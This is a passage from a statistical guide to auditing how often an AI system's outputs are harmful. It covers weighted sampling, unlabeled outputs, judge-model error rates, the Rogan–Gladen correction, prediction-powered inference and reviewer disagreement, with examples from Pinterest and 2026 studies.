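whereas the formula for single outputs uses t instead of t². If the 2,000 harmful outputs fill 400 conversations of five, with the same sampling probabilities as before, the variance is five times as large. The relative standard error is 134%, not 60%. To estimate it correctly, the auditor adds up the harmful replies in each conversation before applying the variance formula.

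The limit that applies when the sample contains no harm also changes. For band C, the limit of 17,900 now applies to conversations with at least one harmful reply. If each conversation can contain up to five harmful replies, the limit on harmful replies is about 89,600. The same reasoning applies to samples of users, who may have hundreds of replies each.

Labeling only one reply per conversation changes each reply's sampling probability. If a conversation is selected with probability π and the auditor picks one of its k replies at random, each reply has probability π/k. Recording π instead would make a harmful reply in a 50-turn conversation count, on average, as one fiftieth of an output. In their test on WildChat, Williams and colleagues regenerated only the final reply of each selected conversation. Their estimates therefore cover only final replies, because earlier ones had no chance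 of selection.

### Selected outputs without a label

A sampled output may never get a label because its record expires, a reviewer skips it or a judge model refuses to process it. If an output is selected with probability π and a selected output gets a label with probability *a*, it contributes to the estimate with probability *πa*. Weighting by 1/π and counting unlabeled outputs as harmless therefore makes each harmful output add *a* on average, instead of 1, to the estimated total.

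The service that Agarwal and colleagues describe waits a set time for a user's response and can then record zero by default if none has arrived. This is reasonable for clicks, where no response usually means no click, but in a harm audit a missing label is not evidence that the output was harmless.

Suppose half of the 16,568 outputs selected from band C expire before review and the auditor counts them as harmless. The band's 200 harmful outputs then count as 100 on average, so the expected estimate of the total falls from 2,000 to 1,900. This 5% bias is small compared with the standard error of 60%, but the effect on the upper limit is much larger. If the auditor found no harmful outputs in band C, they would report an upper limit of 17,900 for the band, when the correct limit from the outputs actually reviewed is 35,800. If the band contained 17,900 harmful outputs, the audit would miss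 them all 22% of the time instead of 5%.

If expiry is unrelated to harm, the auditor can correct the estimate by halving the band's recorded probability. This raises the weight to about 11,950 and the relative standard error to 81%. But users may be especially likely to delete harmful conversations. If 80% of the harmful outputs disappeared, compared with half of the band overall, the corrected estimate for the band would average 80 instead of 200. Where privacy rules allow it, saving a copy of each output at selection avoids the problem.

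Whether a judge model refuses to label an output is especially likely to depend on whether the output is harmful. Suppose the judge refuses to label 20 of the 577 outputs from band A, and 10 of those 20 are harmful. Counting all 20 as harmless gives an average estimate of about 850 for the band, instead of 1,200. Spreading their weight over the other 557 outputs raises it only to about 880. Human reviewers should label all 20 or, if there are too many to label, a random subset with correspondingly larger weights. Even one missing label matters in band C, because a single harmful output there would add almost 6,000 to the estimate.

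### Reconstructing lost probabilities

If the program did not store its probabilities, the auditor may estimate them from the data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested this for methods that use old logs to evaluate a new decision rule. The best estimated probabilities correlated only 0.30 with the true ones, and the error of the weighted estimates grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.9. Diagnostics calculated from the estimated probabilities could also be misleading.

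Schnabel and colleagues had better results with film ratings. Weighting with poor probability estimates was always at least as accurate as ignoring the uneven selection, and sometimes more accurate than weighting with the true probabilities. Their task was easier because the chance of seeing a rating depended only on its value from one to five stars, and their model for estimating that chance assumed the same. An auditor who has the original scores and the sampling code should recompute the probabilities instead of estimating them.

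In the 2026 benchmark, estimates that also used a model's predictions were almost unaffected by wrong probabilities. For the augmented estimate of a harmful total, the bias is

Σ (y − f)(π/q − 1),

where f is the predicted label. If the probabilities are wrong by the same factor throughout a band, this bias disappears when the predictions add up to the band's true total. In band C, that total is exactly what the auditor does not know, so the predictions offer no dependable protection there.

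### Checking the probabilities

The simplest check, which requires no labels, is to compare the sum of the weights with N and the sum for each band with the band's size. In the example, the sum for the whole log has a standard error of 0.8% of N, which is far too large to detect an error confined to band A. The table shows how much each total would change if the true probability in one band were half the recorded one.

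| Band with the error | Shift in the whole log's total | Shift in the band's own total |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.01 standard errors | 12 standard errors |
| B | 0.6 standard errors | 27 standard errors |
| C | 64 standard errors | 64 standard errors |

The auditor should repeat the check for other groups with known sizes, such as days, languages and products. Even then, the check can miss errors that mainly affect harmful outputs. If a filter removed 100 harmful outputs from band A before the draw, the band's estimated total would fall by 0.5%, well within its standard error of 4%.

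Very large weights can make this check unreliable. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied a similar test to more than 100 million ad displays from the advertising company Criteo, where the weights should have averaged 1. Under the most demanding comparison, the average was 0.982 for ads with one product, with a 99% interval of ±0.012, and 0.931 ± 0.048 for ads with two. Both intervals exclude 1. The researchers warn that such averages tend to be too low and that normal intervals fail when the weights are extreme, so they used only one-product ads for their main tests. The example log does not have this problem, because its largest weight is less than 1% of the standard error of the weighted total.

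Replaying the draw is a more exact test. Li and colleagues recommend storing the random number generator's seed so that anyone can reproduce each selection and compare it with the recorded probability. Agarwal and colleagues generate the seed from the record's key and an application ID, and also store the ID of the model behind each decision. The application ID keeps draws for different purposes from being correlated. An audit needs the same separation between its pilot and main sample, because if both used the same random number for an output, the main draw would not be independent of the pilot draw.

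A replay shows whether the program followed its recorded probabilities, but not whether the frame was complete. To test the frame, the auditor can plant known items, such as test conversations from every product, with and without attachments, and look for them in the list of sampling probabilities. If any are missing, the frame has a gap. Testing the draw this way would take far more items, because the auditor would need to plant about 179,000 in band C to expect 30 in the sample. The auditor must remove all planted items before calculating the estimate.

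Whenever Pinterest updates its score model, Dobi and colleagues also run the measurement with both the old and new scores and check that the results agree within their uncertainty. So far, they have seen modest changes in interval width but no shifts in the estimated level. The check works because Pinterest's daily estimates are precise. For the example log, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 85% of the true total, so the same check would detect only very large errors.

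### What an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor needs more than the sampled outputs to run these checks. The developer should provide:

- total traffic by day and product, from a source separate from the sampling program;
- every exclusion rule, with the number of outputs it removed;
- a table of every output in the frame, with its ID, score, score version and sampling probability;
- the sampling code and both versions of the score model;
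- every selected output, including those without a label and the reason the label is missing;
- a way to plant test conversations before scoring begins.

The table doesn't have to include conversation text, and at 50 bytes per output it would be about five gigabytes for the example log. The auditor should choose the random seed only after the developer has submitted the final table. A developer who knew the seed earlier could work out which outputs the program would select, then remove the harmful ones.

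Pinterest stores each run's sampled items with their weights, labels and model versions, so that staff can trace any published figure. Those records are enough to recompute an estimate, but an auditor also needs the sampling probabilities of the unselected outputs to reproduce the whole draw.

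## Errors in the labels

Weighting corrects for uneven selection, but not for wrong verdicts. Let z be the judge's label for an output and y the correct label under the policy. With the right sampling probabilities, the estimate averages

E(Σ I·z/π) = Σ z over the log,

which is the number of outputs the judge would flag if it labeled the entire log. Buying more labels from the same judge brings the estimate closer to that number, which may be far from Y.

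### False alarms and misses

Let r be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Let f now be its false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

Misses can lower the measured rate by no more than the true rate. False alarms can raise it by more than the true rate, because f multiplies the harmless outputs, and the example log has 50,000 of those for every harmful one. If the judge catches all the harmful outputs but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, it flags 2,000 harmful outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is then 12 per 100,000 instead of 2.

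| False positive rate | Measured per 100,000, r = 0.9 | Measured per 100,000, r = 0.5 | False alarms among flagged outputs, r = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101.8 | 101.0 | 98% |

One judge in the table produces the correct rate even though it misses half of the harmful outputs, because it happens to flag an equal number of harmless outputs as harmful.

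In a weighted sample, the problem is false alarms in band C. Under the square-root allocation, the judge labels about 16,568 outputs there. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 outputs, the band has an 81% chance of containing at least one. Each false alarm there adds 5,975 outputs to the estimate, or about 6 per 100,000. These errors raise the standard error from 1.2 to 7.8 per 100,000.

Published false positive rates are often far higher than 1 in 10,000. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge models on conversations with AI companions and found false positive rates from 3% to 90%. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than a benchmark, but if 2 in 100,000 outputs are harmful, even a 1% false positive rate would flag about 500 harmless outputs for each harmful one.

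An auditor can learn very little about f from a judge's overall accuracy. On the example log, a judge that never flagged anything would be 99.998% accurate. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on 92.4% of 2,959 labels, but the researchers had deliberately balanced the sample and warn that the figure does not describe accuracy in the wider population.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's deployment simulation, where the judge flagged self-harm violations in 3.7 of every 100,000 real turns. If it wrongly flagged 2 of every 100,000 harmless turns, more than half of those flags would be false alarms. Williams and colleagues describe their judge prompts as validated but possibly imperfect.

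### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who knows r and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For a judge with r = 0.9 and f = 1 in 10,000, it corrects a measured rate of 11.8 per 100,000 to 2 per 100,000.

In practice the auditor has to estimate r and f from validation outputs, which have both the judge's verdict and a trusted human label. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

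[Var(measured rate) + θ² Var(r) + (1 − θ)² Var(f)] / (r − f)²,

where r and f inside the variances are the estimates. When harm is rare, θ² is tiny and the uncertainty about r hardly matters, but the uncertainty about f enters almost in full.

The correction then subtracts one uncertain number from another of nearly the same size. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 25 of 250,000 outputs that reviewers have confirmed are harmless. The estimated false-positive rate f is 10 per 100,000, with a standard error of 2 per 100,000. That error is as large as the rate of harmful outputs the auditor wants to measure. Reducing it to a tenth of that rate would take 25 million harmless outputs.

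An audit of 20,000 labels would be unreliable even if the auditor knew f exactly, because the number of false alarms in band C varies so much between samples. If the judge misses nothing and the auditor subtracts exactly 10 per 100,000, the corrected rate is below zero whenever the judge flags fewer than two outputs from that band, which happens in half of all audits.

Studies of much more common outcomes have had the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether recommendation models suggest titles missing from a catalog. For one film catalog, the judge's specificity (1 − f) was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. Its judge wrongly matched 3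 of 94 pairs, so the study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below 3.2%. Three errors in 94 pairs are consistent with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

The correction works well for outcomes near 50%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates, using 1,000 test items, 200 validation items and a judge with r = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except at a few rates. They also used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals. Over 100 random splits of the data, the corrected intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

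Lee and colleagues also give a condition for a corrected judge to be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot data met it. When harm is rare and r = 0.9, f must be below about 0.72 times the true rate, or 1.4 per 100,000 in the example log.

### Bounding the false positive rate

Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate f is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms, by the rule of three. If there is one false alarm, it takes about 474,000. Public test sets are far smaller. The largest suite that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, and finding no errors in that many trials only shows that the error rate is below about 0.14%.

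Human reviewers do not need to read all 300,000 outputs. Only a flagged output can be a false alarm, so the judge can label a random sample from the log while people check the few outputs it flags. Almost all the unflagged outputs are harmless, so their count approximates the denominator of the false-alarm rate f. *Who's in Charge?* uses related reasoning for its rarest categories, arguing that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious detections across the full dataset. This implies that f is at most roughly the measured rate, but people still have to check the detections to learn how many are real.

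A limit of 1 in 100,000 would still allow 1,000 false alarms in the example log, half the true number of harmful outputs. An auditor who can collect 300,000 extra judge labels would do better to add them to the main sample and have people check every flagged output. If the final labels are accurate, the larger sample would cut the relative standard error from 60% to 15%.

### Choosing the validation outputs

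The formula requires the average values of r and f over the whole log, but judges make more mistakes on some kinds of output than on others. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs in band A, 0.1% in band B and one in a million in band C. This produces about 376, 979 and 99 false alarms, for an overall f of 1.5 per 100,000. A validation set made of difficult, suspicious-looking outputs might give an f of 2%, which would make the corrected rate negative. A uniform validation sample of 20,000 outputs would have a 75% chance of containing no false alarms.

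The remedy is to validate outputs from the audit's own sample and keep their weights. If reviewers checked the whole sample, they would find about 11 false alarms in band A, each with a weight of 35, and about 3 in band B, each with a weight of 343. The weighted total would be right on average. Dobi and colleagues choose their validation outputs this way because error rates at Pinterest may depend on risk and number of views.

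Reviewing only part of the sample also works if the auditor knows each output's chance of validation. Call this chance v. The auditor can then correct the judge's total directly:

Σ z/π over the sample − Σ (z − y)/(πv) over the validated outputs.

This is the augmented estimate from earlier, with the judge's verdicts as the predictions. It is therefore unbiased for any r and f, as long as the human labels are right and every v is above zero. Statisticians call the general approach prediction-powered inference.

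Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when the validation items are a random subset. For uniform sampling with r = 0.9 and f = 1 in 10,000, their formulas put the Rogan–Gladen variance about 23% higher. But both methods are imprecise at the example log's rate. Even with unlimited judge labels, the basic prediction-powered estimate would have about five times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. A tuned version that gives the judge less weight would have a variance at most 14% lower than the human-only estimate.

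Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when harm is more common in the validation set than in the test data, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. In their simulations the prediction-powered estimate was biased then, which matters for an auditor who reuses an old validation set. If the validation outputs are drawn at random from the current sample, the direct correction needs no assumption about the judge.

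### Reviewing every flagged output again

With r = 0.9 and f = 1 in 10,000, the judge would flag about 35 of the 20,000 sampled outputs, 33 of them harmful. A person can review all 35 in less than an hour. If those reviews are right, the average estimate falls from 11,800 to 1,800 harmful outputs, and the remaining error comes from the 10% of harmful outputs that the judge missed.

The second review has to be accurate too. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of false alarms, the effective f would be 0.5 per 100,000, still a quarter of the true rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form showed the judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. An auditor can reduce this effect by hiding the verdicts and mixing in outputs that the judge passed.

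Pinterest's experts recheck only the most influential violations, and only after an alert. This suits a daily metric, where false alarms mostly push the rate up. In a single audit, however, rechecking labels only if the result is surprisingly high would bias the estimate downwards, so the auditor should decide whether and how to do a second review before seeing any results.

A second review of flagged outputs cannot find harmful outputs that the judge failed to flag. When a sample turns up no harmful outputs, allowing for these misses raises the upper limit, as allowing for missing labels does. For band C, the limit rises from 17,900 to 19,900 if the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs (r = 0.9).

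To measure misses, people have to review outputs that the judge did not flag. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. By the rule of three, a sample of that size can at best show that missed risk is below 0.5% of all conversations, which is 250 times the example log's rate of harm.

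For *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), reviewers checked 4,800 conversations that a language model had called non-toxic and a second check had not flagged as likely errors. Four were toxic, or 0.083%, with an interval of 0.023% to 0.213%. This figure is the share of passed conversations that were toxic, so it doesn't show what share of all toxic conversations the model missed. In the example log, a judge that passed everything would score only 0.002% on this measure, even though it missed every harmful output.

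In the example audit, people could recheck all 577 outputs from band A and get a fair estimate of the judge's sensitivity, r, there. Estimating r in band C is much harder. If people rechecked one in 20 of its unflagged outputs, any miss they found would count for about 119,500 outputs. With r = 0.9, the judge would miss 20 harmful outputs in the band. These would add 2.4 million to the variance, more than the 1.44 million for an entire audit with perfect labels. The value of r in band C therefore remains an assumption, and it may be lower than elsewhere because the screening model has already failed to recognize the harmful outputs there.

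Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic pass-or-fail check flagged nothing in 100 test conversations, while people found 23 separate defects. No correction can recover the true rate from a check that never flags anything. In a later set of conversations, the judge model's notes often described similar problems, but it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. It filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or the cart under brand voice, and the pass-or-fail check did not use those scores. A judge for a harm audit therefore needs a category for every kind of harm in the policy, and the estimate has to use its verdicts.

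### Pinterest's tests of its judges

Dobi and colleagues compare judge models with a single review by a trained non-expert, scoring both against gold sets labeled by policy experts. The table shows differences in percentage points for two policy areas.

| Labeler | Sensitivity, area A | False positive rate, area A | Sensitivity, area B | False positive rate, area B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
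| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

A majority vote of three model calls comes close to a single human reviewer, but individual models differ by up to 18 points in sensitivity. Switching models could therefore change the measured rate substantially even if the content stayed the same.

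A false positive rate cannot be negative, so a single human reviewer in area A must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items in the gold set. That rate would be far too high for the example log, but error rates on a gold set don't indicate those on typical traffic. The gold set in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) deliberately contains extra rare content and difficult cases, and the set for adult content is balanced between violations and other items. Such a set is useful for comparing judges, but not for estimating f in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

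Pinterest launches a metric only if the judge's results are close enough to those of a three-person majority vote. It then keeps sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate. They apply Rogan–Gladen only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. For a measured rate of 2 per 100,000, the first threshold is two false alarms per million harmless outputs. To show that f is below this threshold, an auditor would have to run the judge on 1.5 million harmless outputs and get no false alarms. That is a lot for most auditors, though Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day.

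According to Dobi and colleagues, the false alarms are rarely innocuous, and experts usually find that they contain material close to the policy line. A rate that includes this material may still be informative about users' experience, but it overstates how often outputs break the written policy.

### When human reviewers disagree

So far we have assumed that the human label is correct. But even expert reviewers often disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

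Raw agreement is misleading for rare harm, because two reviewers who call almost everything harmless will agree on almost everything. Tian and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers each flag 36 of the 577 outputs from band A, but they both flag only 27 of the same outputs. They agree on 97% of the outputs, compared with 88% expected by chance, so κ is 0.73. The estimate for the band is about 945 if the auditor counts only outputs that both reviewers flagged, and about 1,575 if one flag is enough. One disputed output in band C would change the overall estimate by about 6,000, so the auditor should decide in advance how to settle disagreements.

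Majority votes help less when reviewers share a misunderstanding. If three reviewers in Pinterest's area A had made independent mistakes, their vote should have lowered the false positive rate by at least about 2.5 points, but the rate fell by 1.9. Tian and colleagues interpret high agreement with low accuracy as a sign that reviewers misread the policy in the same way and need retraining. Low agreement suggests that the policy is unclear or that training has failed.

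### Changing the judge, the model or the policy

Changing the judge can change the measured rate even if the outputs are identical. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), two judge models assessed the same attempts to make AI agents cause harm. One found harm in 46.0% of scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. The other found 23.6% and 19.6%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate was therefore nearly three times Claude Opus 4.8's with the first judge, but only about 1.2 times with the second.

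When harm is rare, a small change in f can look like a substantial change in the rate of harm. If f rises from 1 to 2 per 100,000, the example log's measured rate rises from 3 to 4, an increase of a third, even though the true rate hasn't changed. A constant f can also make real changes look smaller. With f at 10 per 100,000, a doubling of the true rate from 2 to 4 raises the measured rate by only 17%.

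Keeping the judge fixed is not always enough, because its error rates can depend on which model wrote the outputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected estimate put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with an r − f of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

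Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but produced an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. A prediction-powered estimate of +14.9 had the right sign but the wrong size. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models. An auditor who compares a new AI system with its predecessor therefore needs fresh validation outputs from the new system.

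Two measurements that depend on the same judge's labels can agree even when those labels are wrong. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper Pinterest metric based on classifier scores and calibrated with the judge's labels. The metric's 95% interval contained the judge-based estimate in 92% of about 300 checks. The researchers note that both methods share any remaining label errors, so these comparisons cannot reveal those errors.

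When the judge changes, the auditor can have the old and new versions label the same stored sample. Only outputs with different verdicts affect the comparison. If the new judge flags three more outputs in band A and changes nothing else, the estimate rises by about 105, with a standard error of 60. Estimating the same difference from two separate audits would give a standard error of about 1,700. But even if no verdict changes in the band C sample, the two versions' verdicts could still differ on as many as 17,900 of the band's outputs in the full log.

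A new policy changes which outputs count as harmful, so the old and new rates measure different things. Tian and colleagues tie every label to a fixed version of the policy, and Dobi and colleagues periodically relabel older samples to keep the results comparable. If the developer has kept the sampled outputs, an auditor can also relabel them and report the rate under both policies for at least one log.
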